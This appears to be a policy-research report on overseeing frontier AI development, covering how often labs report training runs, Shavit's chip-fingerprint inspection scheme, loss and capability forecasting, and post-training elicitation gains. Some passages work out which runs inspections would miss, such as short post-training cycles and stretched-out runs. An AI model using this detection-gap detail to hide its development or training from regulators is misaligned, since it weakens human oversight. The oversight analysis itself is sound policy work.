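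### How many reports fall within a run

Suppose a training run lasts R days, reports describe the current state of affairs every T days, and the run is equally likely to start at any point in the reporting schedule. On average, R/T reports will describe the run while it is underway. If R is less than T, the chance that no report will is 1 − R/T.

| Reporting interval | Nine-month run | 90-day run | Six-week post-training cycle |
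|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 0.75 reports (25% chance of none) | 0.25 (75%) | 0.12 (88%) |
| Half-yearly | 1.5 | 0.49 (51%) | 0.23 (77%) |
| Quarterly | 3 | 0.99 (1%) | 0.46 (54%) |
| Monthly | 9 | 3 | 1.4 |

Half-yearly reports would suit the nine-month runs that Epoch AI expects, since at least one would describe each model while it was still in training. They would miss about half of the 90-day runs that companies have carried out. Quarterly reports would catch nearly all of the 90-day runs but fewer than half of the six-week cycles.

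The reporting lag makes this worse. If overseers receive each report a month after the date it describes, they will hear about a six-week cycle before it ends only if that date falls in the first 12 days or so of the cycle. Quarterly reports would achieve this for 13% of six-week cycles and about two-thirds of 90-day runs.

If SpaceXAI had reported on 30 June and 30 September 2026, the first report would have come eight days before Grok 4.5 and the second nine days after Grok 4.7, with three releases in between. The June report could have described Grok 4.5 during post-training, if the rules covered unfinished models, but could at most have listed Grok 4.6 as a plan or an early experiment. To keep up with such a cycle on a fixed schedule, a company would have to report about once a month with almost no lag. Alternatively, it could report at the start of each post-training run.

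### How often to inspect the chips

All of these reports depend on the company disclosing the run. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check. Each specialised AI chip would save a fingerprint, at random times, of the model parameters held in its memory. The company would keep a record of every training run, including data, settings and checkpoints. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and ask the company for the record that matches each fingerprint. They could then establish how much compute the run used and test the resulting model, which would give them the independent check that a capability report lacks.

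Shavit calculates how many chips they would need to examine. Compute is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic. Say the rules apply to runs above H FLOP, each chip can do a FLOP a day, and the run lasts R days. The company then needs at least H/(aR) chips, so if it owns N chips, a randomly chosen one took part with probability H/(aRN). If chips save f fingerprints a day on average, the chance that a participating chip saved at least one in the last M days is 1 − e^(−fM), by the same reasoning that gave the chance of a jump between reports. The chance that one inspection exposes the run is therefore

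q = (H / aRN)(1 − e^(−fM)).

The chance that n inspections all miss it is (1 − q)^n. To catch the run with probability p, inspectors need

n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q),

and they can spread these inspections over the length of the run, so each period of M days needs n × M/R of them.

A company with 100,000 H100 chips would need at least 3,800 of them, or 3.8% of its stock, to complete a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP in 30 days. That is roughly half the compute used for GPT-4. If each chip saved a fingerprint every ten days on average, 95% of the chips in the run would have saved one within a month. For a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end, inspectors would have to examine a little over 60 chips a month, and Shavit's table gives 771 a year. To catch a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, they would have to examine only 60 a year, because the run would occupy many more of the company's chips.

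Stretching out the run hardly helps a company hide it. A longer run uses fewer chips at a time, but inspectors get more chances to find one of them, and the two effects nearly cancel. By the same formula, catching the example run within 10 days instead of 30 would take only about 50% more inspections a year. The extra inspections are needed because fewer chips would have saved a recent fingerprint. Saving fingerprints more often would reduce the extra work but slow down the training.

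Shavit estimates that 232 inspectors could watch for runs of 10²⁵ FLOP among 10 million advanced chips worldwide, if each checked 1,000 chips a year. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. The guarantee applies only to runs that reach twice the threshold, because a fingerprint from before a run crosses the threshold doesn't prove that the company broke a rule. The scheme also needs security features that many existing chips lack, and a reliable way to tell AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. Shavit presents these as open problems.

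Lowering the threshold raises the number of inspections roughly in proportion, and a regulator who wanted to keep catching equally capable models would have to keep lowering it. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability shrinks by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If the stock of chips stayed the same, the regulator would need at least three times as many inspections each year as the year before.

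Short post-training runs would be the hardest to find. Catching one that used a hundredth of the main run's compute would require about a hundred times as many inspections. For the example company with 100,000 chips, catching a run the size of GPT-3's (about 3 × 10²³ FLOP) would already take 24,300 inspections a year, or roughly one for every four chips.

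## Measurements during training: how smoothly abilities appear

Chip inspections can show how much compute a training run used, but finding out what the model can do requires testing it. The developer's engineers test checkpoints throughout the run. If these tests reliably predicted what the finished model could do, the developer could warn overseers weeks before training ended.

The most basic measurement is *training loss*, or how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model gets the first three words, and its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to "chocolate". The penalty is 0.69 for a probability of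 50%, 2.30 for 10%, and zero for 100%. The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average penalty over all the tokens in the test text.

Loss falls smoothly as models grow and see more data. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models and fitted the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large both became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) corrected the fit in *Chinchilla Scaling*. With their figures, a model with 70 billion parameters has a loss of about 2.00 after 0.7 trillion tokens and 1.97 after 1.4 trillion, so the second half of the data lowers the loss by only about 1%.

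A real checkpoint from halfway through a run would look worse than that. Developers usually adjust the parameters in smaller and smaller steps towards the end of a run, which lowers the loss, and a halfway checkpoint comes before those smaller steps.

A smooth average can also hide abrupt changes. Suppose an ability matters for one token in 10,000, and learning it cuts the loss on those tokens from 5 to 1. The overall loss falls by only 0.0004, too little to notice. *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that the whole smooth curve might be the sum of many small, abrupt drops like this one.

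*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) found that small language models learned to continue repeated patterns between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training, a leap large enough to cause a visible bump in the loss curve. In a run of 1.4 trillion tokens, that window would be less than 0.2% of the training.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models don't, so that it couldn't have been predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On short arithmetic problems, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, then improved sharply. If dangerous abilities appeared in the same way, an early test could find none even when they were about to appear.

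Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of the leaps came from how researchers scored the tests. For example, if a model must get all ten steps of a task right, and has an independent chance p of getting each one right, its chance of completing the task is p¹⁰. Here, p rises by ten percentage points from each checkpoint to the next.

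| Checkpoint | Success at each step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 0.03% |
| 2 | 55% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 65% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 75% | 5.6% |
| 5 | 85% | 20% |
| 6 | 95% | 60% |

The success rate on the whole task differs by just over one point across the first three checkpoints, then rises by 40 points at the last. A test with 100 attempts would probably record no successes at the first two checkpoints. An overseer who saw only the right-hand column would report a sudden breakthrough, though the model had improved by the same amount each time. Yann Dubois of OpenAI similarly says in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois* that recent progress feels sudden because the tools became reliable enough to be useful in practice.

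Schaeffer and colleagues found this pattern in real models. When they gave GPT-3 partial credit for each correct digit in arithmetic, rather than requiring the whole answer to be right, its scores rose steadily instead of jumping. They also examined the abilities that other researchers had labelled emergent in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests. More than 92% of these appeared under just two scoring methods, one that requires an exact match and one that gives credit only if the model ranks the right option first.

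Some leaps remain when the scoring changes. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) tested checkpoints from models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters. On several benchmarks, all three sizes stayed at the level of guessing until their loss had fallen to about 2.2, then began to improve, and this turning point remained under smoother scores. Chance also plays a part in small models. When Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) repeated the same training from different random starting points in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, some copies acquired an ability while others didn't.

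The critics are probably right about long tasks, which matter most for cyberattacks or automated research. But the leap still matters in practice, because an attack that completes only nine of its ten steps fails. Developers could give overseers earlier warning by reporting the success rate on each step of the task, which rises from the first checkpoint in the table, when the score for the whole task is still practically zero. The example assumes that one mistake ruins the attempt, so a model that learns to notice and repair its mistakes could improve faster than p¹⁰ suggests.

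### Predicting an ability before it appears

Developers have been forecasting loss successfully for years. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the company predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. It also predicted how many problems GPT-4 would solve on part of a programming benchmark, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute. The report also describes a case where prediction failed, on a test of whether a model judges a bet by its odds or its outcome. Larger models had been doing worse on this test, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

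Researchers have since tried this on open models, whose training details anyone can check. In *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) predicted the performance of two larger models by training a series of small ones with 1% of the compute. They predicted the loss on each task's answers, then converted that loss into accuracy. Their predictions were within two percentage points for both larger models on four multiple-choice benchmarks, but were off by an average of 6.9 points on four others. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined published results on 46 tasks and found that performance followed a simple, predictable trend in only 39% of them.

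All of these methods struggle when the small models score no better than chance, because there is no trend to extend. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found a way around this in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They fine-tuned early checkpoints and small versions of an open model on the task itself. Models start to improve earlier with fine-tuning than without it, and earlier still with more examples. The researchers measured how this turning point moved with the number of examples, and extrapolated back to a model given only a few examples in its prompt. In the best cases, they could tell whether a model with four times as much training compute would have the ability. They tested the method on abilities that larger models were already known to have. The method also needs a set of example answers, which may not exist for a dangerous task.

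Outsiders can make some forecasts without any checkpoints. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) used published scores from about 100 models and found that a few underlying factors explained nearly all the differences in the models' scores. Harder abilities rose along a smooth S-shaped curve as those factors improved. The paper also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from its scores on simpler tests. But the method needs a model's own scores, so outsiders can use it on an unfinished model only if the developer shares them.

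Scores also fluctuate from one checkpoint to the next. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) compared how well each of 30 benchmarks separates good models from bad ones against how much its score fluctuates during training. Averaging the scores of several neighbouring checkpoints consistently improved predictions. A developer that tests one checkpoint a month may mistake a fluctuation for a jump in ability, or miss a small jump.

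### Reinforcement learning curves

Loss hardly changes during reinforcement learning, so engineers track how often the model solves problems. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), Khatri, Madaan and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) on finding out whether such curves are predictable. They fitted

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B),

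where R is the success rate after C hours, R₀ is the rate at the start, and A is the ceiling. At C_mid the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the rise is.

For a model with 8 billion parameters, the curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours correctly predicted performance over the next 50,000. For a larger model, a fit to the first 16,000 hours was used to predict performance at 45,000. In these experiments, some choices of method changed the ceiling on performance, while others mostly changed how quickly the model approached it. The test problems resembled the training problems, which were mainly mathematics, so a good fit doesn't mean that anyone could have predicted a new ability in another field.

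Predictions from very early in a run are much weaker. When C is far below C_mid, the formula is approximately

R − R₀ ≈ (A − R₀)(C/C_mid)^B,

and a high ceiling that the model approaches slowly looks the same as a low one that it approaches quickly. Take B = 1. One run can gain at most 40 percentage points and reaches half of that after 10,000 hours, and the other can gain 80 and reaches half after 20,000. After 1,000 hours they have gained 3.6 and 3.8 points, which no ordinary test could tell apart. After 100,000 hours the gains are 36 and 67 points.

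The total gain can be very large. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes R1-Zero, which the company made by applying reinforcement learning directly to V3's base model. Its score on a competition mathematics test rose from 15.6% to 71.0% over thousands of training steps. Testing every few hundred steps would have shown a fairly steady climb, rather than the single jump of 55 points seen by testing only the base model and the final version.

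### OpenAI's loss record and the faster fall in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI published its models' losses on its own code, starting with GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and OpenAI expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most other AI techniques mainly harness the intelligence that comes from training a good predictor, and he proposes loss as a measure for shared safety standards.

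Cotra and Denain, writing for METR, got their sevenfold speed-up by plotting 13 models by date, leaving out OpenAI's newest internal model, and fitting two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint. Going from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate. If the later rate continued, OpenAI would take about five months to get from 0.76 into the range where it expects new abilities, and just over six months to reach the bottom of that range.

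The figure of seven times is imprecise. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend. The loss measurements have problems too. OpenAI admits that the sample of code is small. It also changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) warns that the chart may not correct for this. But that change came long before 2026, so it can't explain a break in February.

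The break also has a less dramatic explanation. gw (2026) points out in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, that OpenAI had failed to scale up its main runs for about two years. The company's president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, the steep line is mostly delayed improvement, and the pace should slow again. That fits the flat stretch before the break, when GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss as GPT-4 nearly three years earlier. Overseers would still face a jump, and the explanation mainly affects how often they should expect another.

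Evidence from Anthropic partly supports both views. The company published its own losses in response to OpenAI, and METR thinks they also fell faster in 2026, though less clearly. Anthropic's losses had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's were fairly flat, which may explain some of the difference. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, highlights a large further drop in an unreleased Anthropic model from November. Each company measured its loss on different text, so outsiders can compare the slopes but not the levels. Differences in training data also make losses hard to compare. For this reason, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, used ten benchmarks instead of loss on a fixed text to compare models trained on different datasets.

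Strangely, neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index bends at the date of the break, according to Techkoll. Three METR researchers suggested in December that models also differ in how well they use a long answer, for example by reasoning step by step. Models with that skill score higher on both indices, but loss on the next token doesn't measure it. If OpenAI improved this skill quickly while its models' loss was flat, and then improved the loss, the indices could have risen steadily throughout. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that received less review than its usual reports.

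Events before 2026 make the hypothesis plausible. Kaplan says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss is excellent for forecasting a model's strength after the main run but does not depend on reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, lists the scores on a capability index that Anthropic uses.

| Model | Loss on OpenAI's code | Capability index |
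|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but only the third-highest score. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 3.7, also had nearly equal losses while their scores rose from 130 to 140.

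*At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress, in general, does not show up in loss. Ivanov took 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and predicted each one's ECI from its base model's loss and its release date. Among models with the same loss, ECI still rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. An overseer who received only loss figures would therefore miss about half of the progress (95% interval 35% to 75%). Ivanov is unsure whether this holds for the leading companies' closed models. His results weaken one criticism of OpenAI's chart, that a test on code flatters recent models because companies now train them on more code. He measured loss on code, web pages and other text, and the choice made little difference.

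Loss reflects improvements in training methods that a count of training compute misses. According to 机器之心, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, each took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Computing the loss at every checkpoint also takes little work, so a developer could easily send overseers the whole curve.

### How closely to space the checkpoints

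During a run that uses the same chips throughout, compute grows in proportion to time, so a 90-day run has used a quarter of its compute by about day 22. A test that day might give a first indication of the finished base model, since the best predictions from Snell and colleagues extended to models trained with four times as much compute. Some company rules call for tests each time compute has grown by a fixed multiple. If that multiple is four, the next test after day 22 would come on the last day, so evenly spaced tests suit the end of a run better.

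The right interval between tests depends on how fast the partial scores are rising. In the ten-step example, testing at every ten-point rise in per-step success gave an overseer two readings, 6% and 20%, between a score near zero and one of 60%. Testing at every 30-point rise could have missed both. If per-step success were rising by two points a day, a developer would have to test every five days to catch each ten-point rise, which would be feasible only with automated tests.

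Slower tests need to start earlier. If METR received a checkpoint halfway through a 90-day run, it could finish measuring the time horizon a month or more before the run ended. If it received one halfway through a six-week post-training cycle, it would finish only one to two weeks before the end, and a report issued a month after the date of the checkpoint would arrive after the cycle was over.

Evenly spaced tests can still miss the effect of a change in the training data. The Allen Institute for AI trained its open model OLMo 2 7B on about 4 trillion tokens, then trained it in a short final stage on better data with much more mathematics. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Team OLMo, 2024) reports that the model's score on grade-school mathematics problems rose from 24% to 67.5% in that stage, which used less than 4% as many tokens as the main run. A developer should therefore test at the start and end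 of each stage, whatever its regular schedule.

Tests of a half-trained base model can't show what reinforcement learning will add, or what people will later get the model to do with better tools and prompts. Developers can fine-tune each checkpoint for a few days before testing it, so that it follows instructions, but that would not have turned V3's base model into R1-Zero. It is also hard to predict from the early part of a reinforcement learning run how high performance will eventually go. Overseers would need fresh results from about the middle of the reinforcement learning run, even if they had already seen every checkpoint of the base model.

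## Experiments on gains made after training

A capability report can go out of date even if the developer never trains another model, because better elicitation or a little fine-tuning can improve a finished one. Both cost much less than the main training run, and people outside the company can do much of this work.

### The compute-equivalent gain

It is hard to compare a web browser that helps a model answer factual questions with a checking program that helps it solve mathematics problems. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, convert such improvements into a common unit, the *compute-equivalent gain*. It is the number of times more training compute that would have produced the same improvement. They define it in four steps:

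1. Measure the performance p of a model trained with compute C, without the technique.
2. Measure its performance p* with the technique.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model would need to reach p* without the technique.
4. Divide C′ by C.

Davidson and colleagues used results from published papers instead of running their own experiments. These results usually allowed them to calculate only a lower bound on the gain from a technique. If a small model with the technique beats a large model without it, the gain is at least the ratio of the large model's training compute to the small model's.

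Toolformer, for example, is a model of about 6 billion parameters that researchers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools. The original training took 1.5 × 10²² FLOP. The fine-tuning ran for 2,000 steps, each with 128 texts of 1,024 tokens. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter for each token, so the fine-tuning took

2,000 × 128 × 1,024 × (6 × 10⁹) × 6 ≈ 10¹⁹ FLOP,

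or less than 0.1% of the original compute. With its tools, the model beat GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and dates. GPT-3 had taken 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP, so the gain was at least 3.1 × 10²³ / 1.5 × 10²² ≈ 20. The same tools did nothing for translation, although one of them was a translator.

| Type of technique | Examples and compute-equivalent gains | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Compute per answer |
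|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer, over 20; web browser, over 13 | 0.01–0.1% | Unchanged |
| Prompting | Worked examples in the prompt, over 26 on one benchmark; step-by-step reasoning, over 9 | None | 5 to 50 times |
| Agent software | Search over possible actions, over 10 on a programming test | None | About 80 times |
| Choosing among answers | A second model rates 100 attempts, over 26 in mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
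| Better fine-tuning data | Imitating a larger model, about 10; cleaned scientific text, about 5 in science and over 67 in mathematics | 2.5–10% | Unchanged |

Most of the techniques that Davidson and colleagues surveyed improved performance as much as increasing training compute at least 5 times would, and some as much as increasing it more than 20 times, typically for under 1% of the cost of training. The figures come from models of 2020 to 2023, and many are probably too high because researchers tend to publish results on the benchmarks where their technique works best. The estimated gain also becomes huge when extra training compute barely helps on a benchmark. In mathematics, one extrapolation found that training on cleaned scientific text and taking a vote among many answers was worth 1.2 million times the training compute. Davidson and colleagues doubt that such figures are plausible.

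A gain measured on a small model may not apply to a large one either. Step-by-step reasoning, for instance, usually helped larger models more. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore defines the gain as a function of training compute, f(C), rather than a fixed number. A model trained by the new method with compute C/f(C) matches one trained by the old method with compute C.

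### What reasoning training added

The largest gain since that survey came from training models to reason at length before they answer. In *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, Epoch AI estimates that this was worth about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute, with estimates ranging from 1 to 100 times. Epoch AI fitted a curve relating training compute to scores for OpenAI's models without reasoning training. Based on this curve, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much training compute to match o1, its likely successor with reasoning training, on a set of PhD-level science questions. The reasoning training probably added less than 20% to the compute.

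Part of the gain comes from the longer answers. Epoch AI separated the effect of reasoning training from that of longer thinking using Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can work with or without extended thinking, and found that the two contributed about equally. In a tenfold gain, each would account for a factor of about three. The estimate assumes that the model is Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, which Anthropic has not confirmed. About 10% of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement.

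Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* argues that gains like this come mostly from drawing out abilities the base model already has. The team behind the open model OLMoE raised its average score from 35 to 48 by improving the post-training, leaving most of the earlier training unchanged. Reinforcement learning on a few thousand mathematics problems can beat fine-tuning on millions of worked solutions, which would be odd if the model were learning the mathematics from scratch. The article accepts that post-training can also teach new skills, and that it is hard to tell when it has.

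Post-training has limits, though. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) varied the compute for both stages and found that the amount of pretraining compute changes how a model improves under reinforcement learning. It also cites earlier evidence that the gains can level off.

### More computing time for each answer

A user can get more from a finished model by paying for more computation. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, gave six models much larger computation budgets than evaluators usually allow. The models could summarise their earlier work when they ran out of memory and submit another answer if they judged the last one wrong.

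| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
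| HealthBench (medical advice) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains differed widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. Evaluators already use large budgets for the two software benchmarks, so the small gains there partly reflect a smaller increase in budget. HealthBench is better evidence that extra computation sometimes doesn't help, because its budget rose more than 600-fold.

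Models also gained more from further attempts when they got feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, further attempts added 25 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was right, and 9 points when they didn't. An attacker trying to break into a computer often gets this feedback by seeing whether the attack worked. The scores without feedback may still overstate the models' ability, because a correct answer counted even if the model later replaced it with a wrong one.

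The study also covers 71 hacking challenges, on which all ten models tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues measure the remaining growth at a budget B as

g = (score at B − score at B/2) / log₁₀ 2,

which is the number of points the model would gain from a tenfold increase if the trend continued. If a model solved 40% of the challenges with 25 million tokens and 43% with 50 million, g would be about 10. An overseer would know from that one number that 43% was not the model's limit.

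Newer models usually made better use of large compute budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models levelled off early, while most of the later ones kept improving as the budget grew. An overseer who tests every model with the same small budget will therefore tend to underestimate progress. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting the whole curve of scores against compute.

### Better agent software

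METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that software companies' programs for turning a model into an agent had no advantage over an evaluator's simpler ones, despite the work companies put into them. It compared Anthropic's Claude Code with METR's own ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, looks at the result and acts again, and OpenAI's Codex with METR's Triframe, in which copies of the model propose and rate several actions before each step.

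METR resampled its results many times to see how often each program gave the longer time horizon. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples with Claude Opus 4.5, and Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5% with GPT-5. Quadrupling the token budget for Claude Code barely changed the result. The companies design these products for a user who checks in from time to time, whereas METR's agents work alone, and GPT-5 under Codex sometimes finished by offering more help even though there was no user. METR also thought that small changes to the prompts might have improved the results moderately.

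Results were very different on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 13.3% on the public games in July 2026, although it had solved open problems in mathematics. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of the low score to the testing software, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. The model therefore had to work out each game again at every step. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletions with summaries, the score rose to 38.3% and the model wrote a sixth as many tokens.

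Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, raised the same model's score to 95.35% without changing its parameters. Their software has the model write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happens in the game, and use it to plan. The test was generous because the games were public and the researchers reran the lower-scoring games with more reasoning effort and kept the better score.

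In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software on games that ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, does not publish. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it scored 99.9% at a lower cost with software that used OpenAI's own memory features. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard software and, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, 100% with the adapted software. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, emphasises that the same model produced both scores.

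Frontier models had scored under 1% in March. Most of the rise since then is due to better models, as even the standard score rose from 0.5% to 70.3% in eight months. But the standard score can mislead an overseer about when the rise happened. It jumped from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July to 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in September, although results on the public games suggest that much of the ability was already there in July.

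METR's null result and the ARC-AGI-3 results are compatible if the gains depend mostly on how good the original setup was. METR had already built software meant to get good results from agents, while ARC Prize had deliberately kept its own minimal. ARC Prize now plans to publish both standard and adapted scores. Overseers need the standard score to compare models on equal terms and the adapted score to judge how much a model can do.

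### How well the techniques combine

A forecast of future gains has to allow for people using several techniques at once. In March 2024, Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, made an attempt for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses risks from AI. They listed techniques by date, reduced the published gains to guess what each would be worth on an average task, and estimated a running total for each of the five types. They then sorted the totals from largest (C₀) to smallest (C₄) and combined them as

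G = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴).

M measures how well the types combine, from 0, where only the largest gain counts, to 1, where the gains multiply in full. By October 2023 the five totals were 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16, which multiply to about 860 million. The formula gives about 1,200 with M at 0.3, about 45,500 at 0.6 and 2.4 million at 0.8.

Lifland and colleagues chose 0.6, which makes the combined gain grow about tenfold a year. With values from 0.3 to 0.8, it grows between fourfold and fortyfold a year. They call the work preliminary, say it involves a lot of guesswork, and ask readers not to take the rate too seriously.

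There is some evidence that techniques combine well. On a question-answering test, one agent method improved results as much as using about 4 times the training compute would, another as much as about 400 times, and the two together as much as about 1,850 times. Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns usually diminish, since multiplying the gains together soon gives absurd totals. Returns from improving a single old model should diminish too. Lifland and colleagues point out that it would be practically impossible to make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming without retraining it. The forecast also includes techniques that use far more compute per answer, so part of the growth comes from using more compute.

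### The elicitation gap

The *elicitation gap* is the difference between what a test finds and the most that anyone could get the model to do. A test result is only a lower bound on ability, and that bound rises as people learn to use the model. Scher argues that the last models researchers got everything out of were the BERT family of 2018, which thousands of them studied for years. Companies now replace models long before anyone has explored them that thoroughly, so nobody can put a confident upper limit on what current models could do.

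Some scores with known dates show how quickly the bound can move for one model. The first three rows below use results that Lifland and colleagues collected on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

| Model and test | Early score | Later score with better software |
|---|---|---|
| code-davinci-002, HumanEval | 47% (released March 2022) | 66% (July 2022) |
| GPT-3.5, HumanEval | 48% (March 2023) | 87% (October 2023) |
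| GPT-4, HumanEval | 67% (March 2023) | 94% (October 2023) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ARC-AGI-3 public games | 13% (July 2026) | 95% (July 2026) |

With the software of October 2023, GPT-3.5 beat the 79% average of four papers' scores for GPT-4 on its own. An overseer who had cleared the older model because only GPT-4 seemed capable enough would have been wrong within seven months. However, the software used roughly 80 to 170 times as much compute per answer, and the four papers' scores for GPT-4 ranged from 67% to 87%, so the early scores are rough. These are also cases in which somebody succeeded, and METR's comparison of agent software suggests that months of work on a product may not improve on the results of a well-run test.

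Test scores can also overstate how useful a model is. According to METR's *Notes*, project maintainers would reject about half of the code changes by recent AI agents that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark. Better elicitation might lower that rejection rate.

How far the bound can rise depends on who has access to the model. Customers of a closed model can change the prompts, tools, software and time per answer. The developer can also apply more reinforcement learning. Once a company publishes a model's parameters, or somebody steals them, anyone with enough chips can apply more reinforcement learning too, and the company can no longer limit how people use the model.

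### How long a finding stays valid

Davidson and colleagues recommend a *safety buffer*, which means applying safeguards at a lower level of capability than the one considered dangerous. The size of the buffer should depend on how old the test result may become before the next report. SaferAI's forecast gives a rough rate of growth, but an overseer also needs to convert a compute-equivalent gain G into a test score. The curve that Lifland and colleagues fitted for HumanEval does this for one benchmark. If a score of 50% would be dangerous, safeguards should start at a score of

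1 / (1 + e^(1.16 log₁₀ G)).

The table assumes that reports lag by one month and that gain grows tenfold a year. Results for fourfold and 40-fold yearly growth are in brackets.

| Reports | Greatest age of a result | Gain since the test | Score at which safeguards should start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 4 months | 2.2 times (1.6–3.4) | 40% (44–35%) |
| Half-yearly | 7 months | 3.8 times (2.2–8.6) | 34% (40–25%) |
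| Yearly | 13 months | 12 times (4.5–54) | 22% (32–12%) |

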